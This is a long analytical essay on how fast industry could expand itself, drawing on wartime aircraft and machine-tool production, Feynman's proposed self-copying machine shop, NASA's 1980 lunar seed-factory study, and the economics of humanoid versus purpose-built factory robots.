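The government kept changing the B-24, and each change required slow, expensive work on the line. Critics called the plant "Will It Run". When Senator Harry Truman visited in 1942 and 1943 while investigating waste in war production, Ford's managers blamed the design changes. They had an obvious interest in doing so, and the official history gives other explanations. According to *The Production Record*, Ford started production later than most airframe makers because it had trouble adapting car methods to aircraft, and it needed more help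 from the aircraft industry than it first requested. Shortages of machine tools and experienced managers also held back many other plants, including some run by established aircraft companies. In December 1942, four other new bomber plants were working at 20% of capacity or less.

Willow Run eventually became what the official history calls the prime example of mass production of aircraft. In April 1944, about three years after the government and manufacturers had signed contracts for the bomber program, it produced 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or one every 62 minutes. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week, so it operated for only 65% of the hours in the month.

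Accounts of Willow Run's total output differ by almost 1,900 bombers because some leave out the kits. The Henry Ford lists 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits, which add up to the often-quoted 8,685. A kit contained 80% of a bomber's parts, and workers in Tulsa and Fort Worth did the final assembly. If each kit counts as 0.8 of a bomber, the plant's output was equivalent to about 8,300 complete bombers. Workers celebrated the "6,000th" bomber in September 1944, but that count probably included kits, because otherwise the plant would have finished only 792 more bombers in its last nine months. The April figure may include kits as well.

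At the time of that celebration, Ford was planning to make 650 bombers a month. The government then cut its order sharply because the war against Japan required the newer B-29. Willow Run had worked at close to its full rate for only about five months before demand for its bombers began to fall.

A slow start would be an even greater disadvantage in a base that doubles every year. If a specialized plant costs the same as an adaptable one but starts production a year later, it has to produce at least twice as much per year to be the better purchase, and more if the design has a limited life.

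### Modification centres

The US Army Air Forces (AAF) wanted manufacturers to keep making the same aircraft, but its crews needed different equipment in the desert, in the Arctic and over the Pacific, and they kept asking for more armour, guns, fuel or radar. The AAF therefore kept the assembly lines running without changes and had the finished aircraft modified elsewhere.

The first modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and 12 were in operation by July. The AAF had expected aircraft manufacturers to run them, but the manufacturers were too busy, so it turned to airlines, whose maintenance shops were suitable. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people. Mechanics in these general-purpose workshops thus produced the aircraft variants that the production lines could not.

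Modifying one aircraft could take from a dozen hours to many hundreds. Consolidated's San Diego plant needed 14,500 hours to build a B-24 airframe in January 1944, so 800 hours of alterations would have added about 5.5%. Mensforth puts the addition at 10% or more in some cases. The centres' 45,000 workers were equal to about 3.5% of the 1.3 million people whom the main aircraft, engine and propeller contractors employed in December 1943. Both comparisons understate the total work, because the AAF's own depots also made many changes. Two depots in Europe, with 28,000 men between them, spent most of their resources on modifications in 1944.

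*The Production Record* concludes that, before 1944, the AAF could not have reduced this burden substantially without unacceptable delays in production. The AAF began putting more changes into the assembly lines in the summer of 1944, once it was confident of getting enough aircraft. The centres were therefore a reasonable choice while the number of planes was the main concern, even though adding a part to a finished aircraft takes longer than fitting it on the line.

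The method works only for changes that mechanics can make after assembly. They can add a gun or a radio to a finished bomber, but they can't give it a fundamentally different wing. Similarly, a self-expanding base could make standard robots on a dedicated line and fit different grippers or sensors in a separate workshop. A new kind of joint inside the arm would still require changes to the line.

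### Cheap tooling in Britain

British manufacturers more often made changes during production and accepted some disruption. Mensforth counts an average of six to ten important modifications a month for one fighter and one heavy bomber between 1942 and 1944. Early in an aircraft's production, there could be several hundred minor changes and corrections a week. According to a study published by the RAF, the British industry remained highly flexible even as it improved its methods and hired many unskilled workers.

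This was affordable partly because much of the tooling was cheap. Three methods that British factories used for sheet metal show how they combined speed with adaptability:

- In a rubber press, a thick rubber pad pushes the sheet around a punch, so the plant needs only half of a die, and compressed wood is often hard enough. One press could make more than 20,000 parts a week.
- A high-speed router cut several sheets at once by following a template of plywood, fibre or mild steel.
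- Stretching machines pulled metal sections into shape over a form. For one type of fuselage part this took 20 minutes, compared with seven hours by hand.

The presses were expensive, but they worked for any part that fitted, and a design change cost little more than a new piece of wood. American firms used rubber presses too, and Mensforth considers the two countries' methods broadly similar. As production runs grew longer, American firms increasingly used full blanking dies, which cut a part's outline in one stroke. The first dies of this kind were hard to adapt to design changes, but toolmakers later found simpler and cheaper ways to make them.

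Mensforth also doubts that the more elaborate handling equipment was worth buying. He found that on assembly lines making fewer than 250 aircraft a month, simple trolleys gave almost all the savings of a mechanical conveyor for much less capital. Willow Run exceeded that rate at its peak, but most British factories were far below it.

### Tooling, learning and labour

Britain's aircraft output per head of population was, at its peak, about a fifth lower than that of the United States, despite bombing and the dispersal of its factories. But its workers were considerably less productive, which Mensforth attributes mainly to the size of the factories. A typical British assembly plant made about ten aircraft a week, compared with nearly 60 at a typical American plant.

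He adjusts for this with a rule that American manufacturers used, according to which each doubling of output reduces the labour per aircraft to 80% of what it was. A sixfold difference in the production rate then gives

0.8^(log₂ 6) = 0.56,

so the larger plant needs 56% as much labour per aircraft. Mensforth's own correction, a factor of 1.75, is almost the same:

| Pounds of airframe per employee per month | 1943 | 1944 |
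|---|---|---|
| Britain, actual | 49 | 62 |
| Britain, adjusted to American production rates | 86 | 109 |
| United States | 69 | 110 |

The adjustment removes the whole American advantage in 1944. Special tooling may still have been important, because plants with a higher production rate also bought more of it. The 80% rule combines the effects of that tooling, practice and a finer division of labor.

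Better evidence comes from two British factories that made the same aircraft with very similar equipment. One made 15 a week and the other 55, and the larger factory needed about half as many labour hours per aircraft. The 80% rule predicts a reduction of only about a third. Larger-scale production can therefore save much labour without any change in machinery, perhaps because workers with a narrower task become quick at it sooner.

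American plants also improved quickly whether or not they copied Ford. *The Production Record* shows that for seven airframes made by aircraft companies, the hours needed to build each one fell by between 28% and 59% during 1943. Learning wasn't the only cause, because these companies were also adopting assembly lines and better tools. But other plants were making large gains with less rigid methods than Willow Run's, so its steel dies can't explain all of its later efficiency.

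Special tooling also let manufacturers divide skilled work into simple operations, so they could hire people who had never worked in a factory. This was essential in the United States, where the aircraft workforce grew about twentyfold between January 1940 and December 1943. An automated base might not need this benefit. If robots could copy the skills of the best worker, a plant would have less reason to buy tooling that made the work easy, though it would still have reason to buy tooling that made the work faster or more accurate.

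Labour hours are also a poor guide to how fast capital could reproduce itself. Manufacturers had little reason to economize on equipment, as a self-expanding base would have to, because the American government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. By the end of 1943 the country clearly had more munitions plants than it could use. Even so, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that the AAF authorized more than $600 million for facilities in 1943 and 1944, much of it to retool plants for later models.

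## Machine tools that make machine tools

Ford's bomber plant and Chrysler's tank arsenal needed machine tools before they could make anything, and so did the firms that built those machine tools. Few other capital goods contribute so directly to their own production. A shop full of lathes, mills and grinders can make most of the metal parts for another such shop or for a special-purpose machine, whereas a sugar refinery makes nothing that goes into building another refinery.

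### What the basic machines can make

In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA headquarters, examined whether a machine shop could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reprint much of his report. It describes each machine by the shapes it can produce:

- A lathe makes round parts, such as shafts and pulleys, and cuts screw threads.
- A drill press, or the more accurate jig borer, makes groups of parallel holes in exact positions.
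- A milling machine makes flat faces and straight grooves.
- A grinder sharpens cutting tools and finishes flat surfaces.

Most of a lathe's own metal parts have round, flat, threaded or bored surfaces. Its spindle is a round shaft, its carriage slides on long flat surfaces, a threaded rod moves the carriage, and its gearbox is a block with accurately bored holes.

Bradley's test for whether a machine shop can replicate itself is to list the parts of every machine in it and check whether the shop can make each one. If it can, it can make another shop, given materials, energy and correct operation. He concluded that a suitably designed shop would pass, except for some items that come from outside, including motors or belts, abrasives, furnace heaters and basic steel stock. He didn't build one, though hobbyists have made lathes, drill presses and milling machines from simpler tools.

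Bradley wanted to show that the shop worked with human operators before replacing them with mobile manipulators, which he called "factons". The shop could make most of a facton's parts, but not its computer chips. He noted that copying itself would use only a tiny fraction of what the shop could do. With a different program, the same machines could make equipment for processing minerals or collecting solar power.

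Toolmakers keep each generation of machines from being less accurate than the last by using methods that produce a better surface than the one they started with. For example, rubbing three metal plates together in alternating pairs, with abrasive between them, gradually makes all three flat. A shop has to spend some time on such work in every generation.

### From guns to cars

Many American industries could use the same machines. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces machines and skills from gun making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for shaping gunstocks could also shape lasts, the wooden forms on which shoemakers build shoes. Gun makers were using dies to forge parts by 1827, and sewing-machine makers took up the method in 1856. The first American bicycles came from a corner of a sewing-machine factory in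 Hartford, Connecticut, in 1878.

Making the later products also led to better machine tools. A bicycle's ball bearings need hardened balls of identical size, and only grinding could make them accurately enough. Locomotive builders then made crankpins on lathes developed for bicycle hubs. By 1905 many firms that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars, and the car industry became the machine-tool makers' largest customer, buying 25–30% of their output.

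Rosenberg called this pattern technological convergence. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, emphasizes Rosenberg's related idea that the machine-tool industry accumulated knowledge its customers could draw on. A new industry could therefore start with existing tools and toolmakers. But the products Rosenberg studied were all assembled from cut and formed metal, so we can learn little from his history about how easily a machine shop could move into chemicals or electronics.

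Machine makers became more specialized as their markets grew. Until about 1840, a typical firm made many kinds of machinery for customers nearby. British visitors in the 1850s still found American factories that built both locomotives and spinning machinery, partly because demand for one product alone was not always enough to keep a large factory busy. Railways then cut the cost of shipping machines, so more firms could specialize in a few types.

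Brown, of the University of Virginia, found that American makers of machine tools, locomotives and stationary steam engines could not fully standardize their products between 1850 and 1925 because customers had too much influence on design. A self-expanding base that ordered its own machine tools could choose a few standard models, which would be easier to produce on dedicated lines.

### Wartime output

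The US machine-tool industry expanded rapidly during the Second World War. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943) gives official figures for the industry's labour, but not for its output. The workforce grew from 30,800 in January 1939 to a peak of 122,600 in January 1943, and the average working week lengthened from 38 hours to more than 52. By April 1943 the workforce had fallen to 118,800, and many plants were converting to munitions.

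Estimates of output come from less reliable sources. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* puts deliveries at $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, which uses figures from the machine-tool builders' association, gives $775 million for 1941 and a forecast of $1.5 billion for 1942. Rosenblatt (2018), a partisan popular history, counts machines instead of dollars.

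| Measure | Start | End | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 1.17 million, January 1939 | 6.47 million, December 1942 | 5.5 times | 19 months |
| Value of output | $200 million, 1939 | $1.5 billion, forecast for 1942 | 7.5 times | 12 months |
| Number of machines | 34,000, 1938 | 307,000, 1942 | 9 times | 15 months |

A popular claim that output rose fifty-fold is therefore far too high. Rosenblatt puts output in the worst years of the Depression at 10,000 machines a year, and even from that level the rise to 307,000 was only about 31-fold.

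Between 1939 and 1941, hours worked increased about 2.7 times and the value of deliveries about four times. Some of the difference probably came from higher prices and better methods, and some from subcontractors, whose labour the official figures leave out.

A doubling time of 12 to 19 months is close to the one to two years estimated for a self-expanding base, but the resemblance is partly accidental. The industry added about 90,000 workers and ran its existing machines for longer hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 61 established firms employed 64% of the industry's workers in October 1939 and 67% in April 1943, so growth came mainly from firms that already had plants. But machine-tool makers sold most of their output to other industries, and early in the war about half may have gone abroad, according to TIME. In a base designed to grow as fast as possible, more of these tools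 could have been used to make further tools.

The industry also had much to gain from better equipment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it made mass production possible elsewhere while it "was itself unmechanized".

### Feynman's five-week shop

Carl Feynman, an engineer who has worked on robots and supercomputers, proposes a machine that would copy itself much faster in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre on each side and weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a tool grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall that does the machinist's job. An AI in a distant data centre does most of the thinking.

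Feynman starts with the price of an ordinary machine shop, subtracts the cost of its steel, and treats the rest as wages. This gives about one year of a machinist's work to make another shop. A professional machinist he asked agreed, which he regards as weak evidence. He then makes three adjustments:

- The machines are a fifth of normal size. If their parts move at normal speed, they have a fifth of the distance to travel, so the work takes a fifth of the time.
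- The shop never stops, so it works about four times as many hours as a person.
- The robot is clumsier than a machinist, which doubles the time.

The copying time is

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year,

or about five weeks. A shop that doubles every five weeks becomes about a thousand shops in a year.

The starting figure could easily be too low. Feynman thinks it is too high, because a machine's price also covers transport, marketing and profit. But the factory that made the machine probably had specialized equipment and years of practice making the same model, so a dollar of wages there may produce far more than it would in a small general-purpose shop. One sceptic in another online discussion guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even excluding the electronics and other parts that such a shop can't realistically make.

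If the sceptic meant five years of one machinist's work, Feynman's adjustments can be applied to both figures:

| Machinist's time to copy a shop | Size of machines | Copying time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One-fifth | 5 weeks | about 1,000 times |
| 1 year | Full size | 6 months | 4 times |
| 5 years | One-fifth | 6 months | 4 times |
| 5 years | Full size | 2.5 years | 1.3 times |

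The size adjustment matters as much as the disagreement over labour. It is reasonable for moving and cutting, but small machines must also be made more precisely. If a full-size bearing has to be accurate to 0.02 millimetres, a copy at one-fifth scale has to be accurate to 0.004 millimetres to fit equally well. A shed this small also can't make a large press. Feynman's plan is to multiply at the small scale, then build successively larger machines.

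### Objections from people who know machine shops

The Autofac imports all its electronics. Feynman estimates that steel makes up 92% of its materials by weight, lubricant and cutting fluid 6%, and everything else 2%. A reply to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* points out that weight is a poor measure of effort, because the 2% includes the parts that are hardest to make. A later count of imported parts therefore needs to include their value as well as their mass.

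Cutting tools are another difficulty, because modern shops use tungsten carbide inserts, which the Autofac can't make. Feynman would go back to steel cutters. The shop would cut a tool from soft steel, harden it in the oven, and use it until it wore down. It would then soften the tool, cut a new edge, and harden it again. Critics reply that the best tool steel needs uncommon metals and careful heat treatment, while simpler tool steels wear out sooner. With either kind of steel, the shop would spend more time making and changing cutters.

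General-purpose machines can make some parts only very slowly. The core of an electric motor is a stack of thin steel plates, which factories stamp out with dies. Milling each plate separately would take far longer, and Feynman agrees that it would be madness. Wire is quick to draw, but lathes and mills are poorly suited to making the hard die it is drawn through.

The most useful reply comes from someone who worked at a company that had spent more than a decade trying to automate machining completely. Its robot-loaded cells often ran unattended for six hours or more. But once or twice a shift, an operator had to replace the cutting inserts and then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size, which took up 6% to 25% of an eight-hour shift. Operators also cleaned parts to prevent false measurements, and some jobs needed attention every 15 minutes because of tangled metal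 chips. Even so, the cells produced more than manual machining and made the company a lot of money.

Feynman answers that a capable robot could do most of these jobs. Programmers could also fix a software fault for all shops at once. But each shop's need for human help has to fall quickly. If each shop requires ten minutes of human attention a day, a thousand shops need about 21 full-time helpers, and a million shops need about 21,000. At Feynman's growth rate, a thousand shops become a million in a year. He calls a fast enough decline "a hope and only a hope".

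Designing reliable equipment would also take a lot of work. The former employee estimates that a complete set of designs and software for making almost any metal part would require 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. Two of the company's robots failed because badly routed wires bent too often. AI could do much of this engineering, but finding wires that break after months of bending would still require testing.

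### A general core that builds special machines

Feynman's shop includes some specialized equipment. Besides the mill and lathe, it has machines for drawing wire and rolling sheet, a tool for rolling screw threads, and attachments for grinding bearing balls and winding motors. He included them because they save so much labour. The sceptic who guessed five years expected repetitive jobs such as making screws to take up much of that time, so the two estimates may differ partly because they assume different equipment.

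The break-even calculation for a dedicated line also works for a single special machine, with hours in place of dollars. Rosenblatt repeats a wartime example from the head of the machine-tool builders' association, in which a special machine for drilling and finishing a set of holes in an aircraft engine's crankcase cut the job from 132 minutes to 23. If making that machine took 300 hours on general-purpose tools, it would save that much time after about 165 crankcases. For a run of 50, the shop would do better to use its ordinary machines.

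Special machines are more useful when many shops share them. Suppose each new shop needs 1,000 screws and a thread roller makes one a second. The roller could supply a shop in 17 minutes and would then stand idle until the next shop was built. Running all year, it could supply more than 30,000 shops. A fast-growing base would probably make screws in a few specialized plants instead of giving every shop its own roller. The attachments in Feynman's design are a sensible compromise at a small scale, because the lathe can do other work when it isn't winding motors.

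General-purpose machines remain useful when the product changes. If engineers redesign the crankcase, the machine built to drill the old one may be scrap, but the lathes and mills that made that machine can make its replacement. As in Drexler's scheme, the general-purpose machines can be slow and still support fast production, because the specialized machines make the millions of identical parts.

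The required size of this general core depends on how often designs change. If a base doubles every year and its special machines never become obsolete, the core has to build new ones at a rate of 69% of the existing stock per year. If each machine becomes obsolete after three years, the rate rises only to 79%, because most of the stock is less than three years old. If each becomes obsolete after one year, the rate rises to 139%, so the core needs about 75% more capacity than with three-year designs.

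## How many kinds of machine and process self-reproduction needs

Feynman's machine shop makes most of itself by weight, but none of its electronics. Engineers use the term closure for the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system makes for itself. Outside suppliers must provide the rest, so they have to grow along with the system.

A claim of closure means little unless it specifies what the system starts from. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), NASA's study of self-copying factories, gives the trivial example of a robot that reproduces just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Freitas and Merkle describe a less trivial case, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc's 1998 factory, where a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots from parts that people supply. Starting from metal bars and plates is harder, and starting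 from ore is harder still.

### Closure by mass, part types and value

Suppose a 1,000-tonne system makes 96% of its own mass, so each copy needs 40 tonnes of imports. Growing from one system to 1,024 takes ten doublings, or 1,023 copies, and 40,920 tonnes of imports. Importing every copy whole would take 25 times as much.

Half of those imports are for the last doubling. If the system doubles every year and outside suppliers can deliver 4,000 tonnes a year, a shortage begins in the eighth year, when the system needs parts for 128 copies and gets enough for 100. From then on, the system can add only 100 copies a year, however many are already running. Raising closure from 96% to 98% would halve the imports per copy but delay the shortage by only one year.

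The same system can have very different closure by other measures. Suppose it contains 5,000 kinds of part and imports 1,500 of them, and that home-made parts are worth $20 a kilogram and imported ones $500:

| Measure | Made by the system | Imported | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 960 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 96% |
| Kinds of part | 3,500 | 1,500 | 70% |
| Value | $19.2 million | $20 million | 49% |

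Mass is the right measure for a factory on the Moon, where the rocket is the main expense. On Earth, value is more useful because it roughly reflects how much work and equipment the suppliers need. The number of part types is a guide to how much design work remains before the system can do without suppliers.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Feynman imagines a billion copies of his shop. Each needs only about a kilogram of electronics and other special materials, but together they would need a million tonnes.

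### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team met in the summer of 1980 to consider whether a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon could make another 100 tonnes of itself each year from lunar soil and sunlight. It distinguished three tests: whether the factory can make every kind of part, enough of each, and all of them fast enough.

To design such a factory, engineers list everything in it and look for items it can't make. They add a machine to fill each gap, then check whether the new machine contains parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose the first design has N kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of m further kinds. If m is less than 1, the list ends at

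N + Nm + Nm² + … = N / (1 − m).

A design that starts with 1,000 kinds ends with 2,000 if m is 0.5 and with 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Finding m requires designing the machines.

Freitas and Gilbreath also report a more general argument that a finite set of machines must be enough, because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts. This is true, but it doesn't limit the size of the set, which could have a million members.

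The team carried out the procedure most fully for chemicals. It began with structural metals, building materials and electronic materials, then added the substances needed to extract them, and the substances needed to make those. The list stopped growing at 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 other process chemicals.

A factory can have every element it needs and still not have enough of one. The factory would process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year and get about 200 kilograms of hydrogen, which it needs for water, ammonia and acids. The planned uses take 95% of this and leave 5% for leaks. According to the study, one major leak could endanger the whole factory.

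The evidence for the number of kinds of part is weaker. The team assumed that parts weigh 0.1 kilograms on average, which gives a million parts, and that there are 1,000 copies of each, which gives 1,000 kinds. It did not compile a parts list, which it estimated would take tens of thousands of hours, and instead argued from the kinds of part common in machines on Earth, such as bolts, shafts, springs and hoses.

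The study estimated that industry uses perhaps 300 fundamentally different fabrication techniques and chose four for the seed factory: plaster casting, depositing metal from vapour, extrusion and laser machining. These four cover only ordinary parts, and chip making and chemical processing need their own equipment. The study also describes the four techniques mainly for metal, rock and ceramics, although factories usually make hoses and gaskets from rubber or plastic. It is good evidence that a small set of chemicals can support itself, but it doesn't establish that four fabrication techniques are enough.

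### Why the counts differ

Other designs give quite different numbers. Freitas and Merkle describe a company called Science Network that designed a $3.2 million assembly plant to make more than 700 kinds of "mini-plant", small factories in shipping containers. The mini-plants make products ranging from nails and concrete pipe to machine tools and batteries. Freitas and Merkle found no information on whether the assembly plant could copy itself, though they thought it plausible.

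| What someone counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries in Feynman's equipment list | 13 |
| Main subsystems of NASA's factory | 11 |
| Components of its chemical section | 13 |
| Subsystems of one of those components, an acid plant | 34 |
| Fabrication techniques in wide use, NASA's estimate | about 300 |
| Kinds of mini-plant from one assembly plant | more than 700 |
| Industries in the most detailed US input-output tables | 402 |

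The NASA rows show how much a count depends on how finely the engineer divides the system. The chemical section is one of 11 subsystems, but it has 13 components. One of those components, a plant that uses hydrofluoric acid to separate metals from soil, has 34 subsystems and 111 pipe junctions, each with at least one valve. All of these counts are correct, so someone could make self-reproduction look easy or hard by choosing among them.

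The number of industries also depends on how finely statisticians divide the economy, and a finer division adds no new machines. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others. BEA publishes them for the American economy at four levels of detail, with 15, 71, 138 or 402 industry groups. BEA (2018) used 405 in the most detailed tables for 2007 and 2012. The data company IMPLAN splits the 402 into 528, partly by dividing electricity supply into nine industries according to how the power is generated or transmitted.

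Industries also don't correspond one-to-one with processes. Makers of pumps, aircraft and machine tools all mill metal, while a single chemical industry may use dozens of processes. One machining centre can mill, drill and bore, so there can be fewer machines than processes. The tables also include services that have little to do with building machines. Economists can still use the tables to estimate growth rates, because the estimates depend on the flows between industries, not on the number of industries.

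The tables do describe a system known to work. Freitas and Merkle quote the argument that American factories, taken together, must be able to make more factories, since they made the existing ones. They present this as proof that complete closure of materials and energy is possible. The claim is safe for the world as a whole, but a little too strong for the United States today, which imports many of its electronics, as noted in a reply to Feynman.

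They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex, which took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of its finished cars. The complex had closure for cars, but to reproduce itself it would also have had to make its own blast furnaces, presses and machine tools.

The world economy gives an upper limit on the number of kinds needed, since it contains much that a self-expanding base wouldn't need. Nobody has found the lower limit. Freitas and Gilbreath say the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

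### Fewer kinds or better ones

A designer can reduce the number of kinds by giving up materials and processes that are useful but hard to supply. The NASA study measures the effect for chemical elements. Let O be the share of an element in the finished factory, I its share in the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The soil needed per kilogram of factory is then

R = O / (E × I).

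Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but only 0.00144% copper, and the study assumes that 93% of each metal can be recovered. If the factory is 10% aluminium, supplying that aluminium takes 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, whereas supplying copper for even 1% of the factory takes about 750 kilograms. The study's factory cuts its wire from aluminium sheet.

The element that is hardest to obtain determines how much soil the whole factory has to process:

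| Composition of the factory | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory, full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler list of materials Americans use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| NASA's lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so nearly all the digging is for the last 10%. The study therefore suggests that importing the last 5 or 10% may be cheaper. The difference in digging would be smaller on Earth, where geology has concentrated copper and other scarce metals into ores.

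Doing without an element can also mean using a less efficient process. Manufacturers usually make nitric acid with a platinum catalyst, but platinum is very scarce on the Moon. The study therefore proposes passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric arc, which uses more electricity and converts 2.5% of the gases under ideal conditions.

Standard parts have a similar drawback. If all machines use only four types of screw, the base has few screw designs to maintain and makes each type in huge numbers, which suits a dedicated production line. But some machines will have heavier screws than they need, and others will need extra screws because the right size doesn't exist.

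Adding more kinds of part is worth the design cost only if the base will make enough copies of the factory. Suppose a factory with 1,000 kinds of part costs $10 million per copy. A version with 5,000 kinds does the same work for $9 million, but each extra kind costs $50,000 to design. The extra design work costs $200 million and pays for itself after 200 copies, during the base's eighth doubling. If AI cut the cost of each design to $5,000, the extra work would pay for itself after 20 copies, during the fifth doubling.

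A base would therefore do well to start with few kinds of machine and add more as it grows. It could buy the rest from existing suppliers at first. One commenter on Feynman's proposal points out that there is little reason to build a self-sufficient shop in Shenzhen, where nearby firms already sell almost any part.

### Chips, bearings and chemicals

Some items are imported in nearly every design. Freitas and Gilbreath call them "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts but can't make. Their examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space factories put such imports at 4 to 10% of mass, but those factories were meant to make other products, not copies of themselves.

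Chips are the clearest case of a product that needs many kinds of equipment. To make one, a plant coats a silicon wafer with thin films, projects a pattern onto it with light, etches away part of each film, and adds small amounts of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. These steps need separate equipment, because a furnace that heats wafers evenly can't also focus light on them. They also need extremely pure materials, and the NASA team wanted silicon up to 99.9999999% pure. The team estimated that the chip-making equipment would weigh about 7 tonnes, but this was for the much simpler chips of 1980.

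Each chip-making machine is specialized for a particular process, but the same equipment can make many different chips. A plant can make a new chip by changing the masks that carry the chip's pattern, as long as the design doesn't need finer features than the machines can produce. Frequent changes in chip design therefore don't have to make most of the plant obsolete.

The larger problem is scale, since one machine can make far more chips than a small base needs. Freitas and Merkle consider a machine of several tons that makes one chip a minute, or about 526,000 a year. If each copy of a factory needed 1,000 chips, that would be enough for 526 copies a year. A base that started with one factory and doubled every year wouldn't build that many annually until its eleventh year. Real chip plants contain many such machines, so a small base has good reason to import chips even if it knows how to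 make them.

Making ball bearings takes less equipment but requires great accuracy. NASA's plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 millimetres over small dimensions, while the balls in a good bearing differ by around a thousandth of a millimetre or less. A lathe would transfer its own errors to every ball, so factories roll many balls together between grooved plates, which wears down the high spots on each.

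Designers can replace some ball bearings with bushings, plain sleeves in which a shaft turns. Bushings are easy to make on a lathe, and NASA's list of common parts includes them. But they usually have more friction and need more lubrication than ball bearings, so using them in a fast spindle could make the machine tool perform worse.

Chemical plants are harder to simplify because each reaction needs its own temperature, pressure and container. Hydrofluoric acid attacks ordinary vessels, so the NASA team considered special steels and linings of wax or plastic. Such equipment would make up much of the factory. The team estimated that the chemical section would weigh 15 to 76 tonnes, compared with 0.1 to 20 tonnes for the section that shapes parts.

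Some of these processes also have a minimum size. A consultant to the NASA team thought an acid plant couldn't usefully weigh less than about a tonne. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Feynman guesses that a steelworks has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, since a smaller batch has more surface for its volume and loses heat too quickly. By his figures, one steelworks of that size could supply 15,000 of his shops. A closed system has to be big enough for the smallest workable version of every process it uses, even if most of them stand idle at first.

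### What general-purpose robots can replace

A capable robot could replace many kinds of handling equipment. NASA's factory has separate machines for mining, paving, assembly, transport and repair, which together weigh about 22 tonnes. If one robot design with different tools could do all five jobs, the base would have fewer kinds of machine to design and could make more of each. It would still need the digging and paving tools, and a vehicle might carry heavy loads more efficiently.

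The robot would change little in the chemical section, where the NASA team expected materials to move in sealed vessels under simple automatic control, with robots needed only for repairs. Similarly, Freitas and Merkle reported in 2004 that automation in chip plants was already approaching 100%, yet the plants still needed separate equipment for each physical process.

Robots can reduce the number of shaping processes as well as handling jobs. The casting robot in the NASA design would carve moulds in soft plaster with about 100 shaping tools and at least a dozen general carving instruments, so the factory wouldn't need a permanent die for every part. This works because the shape of the mould depends on how the tool moves. The results of welding, painting and much of machining also depend on how the tool moves, so a robot with good control could replace several special machines if speed didn't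 matter much.

Speed often matters, however. To make a million parts in a year, the casting robot would have about 30 seconds for each mould. If a complicated mould took ten minutes to carve, the factory would need either 20 robots for that work or a stored pattern that could press the shape in one motion. The study therefore gives the robot a library of patterns, one for each small or medium-sized part, weighing about 100 kilograms in total.

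## Humanoid robots in existing factories or factories redesigned for automation

Existing factories suit human bodies. An owner who wants to automate the jobs people still do there can either buy humanoid robots and leave the building as it is, or redesign the factory so that simpler machines can do the work. The robots in NASA's lunar design didn't need a human shape, because the factory had never had human workers.

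### The case for humanoids

Leaving the factory as it is would save time as well as money. Epoch AI estimates that retooling an American car assembly plant takes six to ten months, and that building a new one takes more than two years in most Western countries. A robot that fits the existing plant could start work as soon as it was trained for the job.

But simpler machines already make most of a factory's motions. In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Moulin (2025), who runs the specialized warehouse robot company Exotec, asks whether anyone would choose a humanoid over a dishwasher to wash the dishes. He compares humanoid prices of $50,000 to $250,000 with a $1,000 dishwasher, but the small humanoid that Binder mentions costs far less than $50,000. The comparison also leaves out the person who loads the dishwasher and puts the plates away. In many of the remaining factory jobs, a worker similarly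 loads parts into a special-purpose machine that presses or welds them.

Moulin adds that most makers of purpose-built robots promise payback in about five years. Payback estimates for humanoids range from weeks to months, but they assume a robot that can already do everything a worker does.

Even for loading and fetching, a robot may not need legs. Legs help on stairs and rough ground, but builders can design a new factory without stairs. According to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs, and its chief product officer told reporters that wheels can be much more useful. At Hyundai's car plant in Georgia, flat wheeled robots slide under finished cars, lift them and carry them to the testing stations, a job that drivers do in most factories.

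A single design that suits many jobs could sell in large numbers, which should make it cheaper. If one humanoid design replaces ten specialized ones, it has ten times the output of each, or 3.3 doublings. At the rates of cost reduction that Davidson and Hadshar expect, its cost would fall by between 37% and 90%. The advantage is probably smaller, because different kinds of robot can share motors, gears and sensors. A humanoid is also more complicated than most of the machines it would replace. Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

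The hands are the hardest of those parts to get right. Tesla has nearly settled the rest of the robot's mechanical and electrical design but is still working on the hands' custom gears, structure and durability. *Toward deep automation* mentions a single robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation, training and support. The essay also gives a reason to expect lower prices. A Chinese maker of chess-playing robots told the BBC that an expensive arm would have pushed its product's price to around $40,000, and that AI-assisted engineering had brought the cost down to $1,000.

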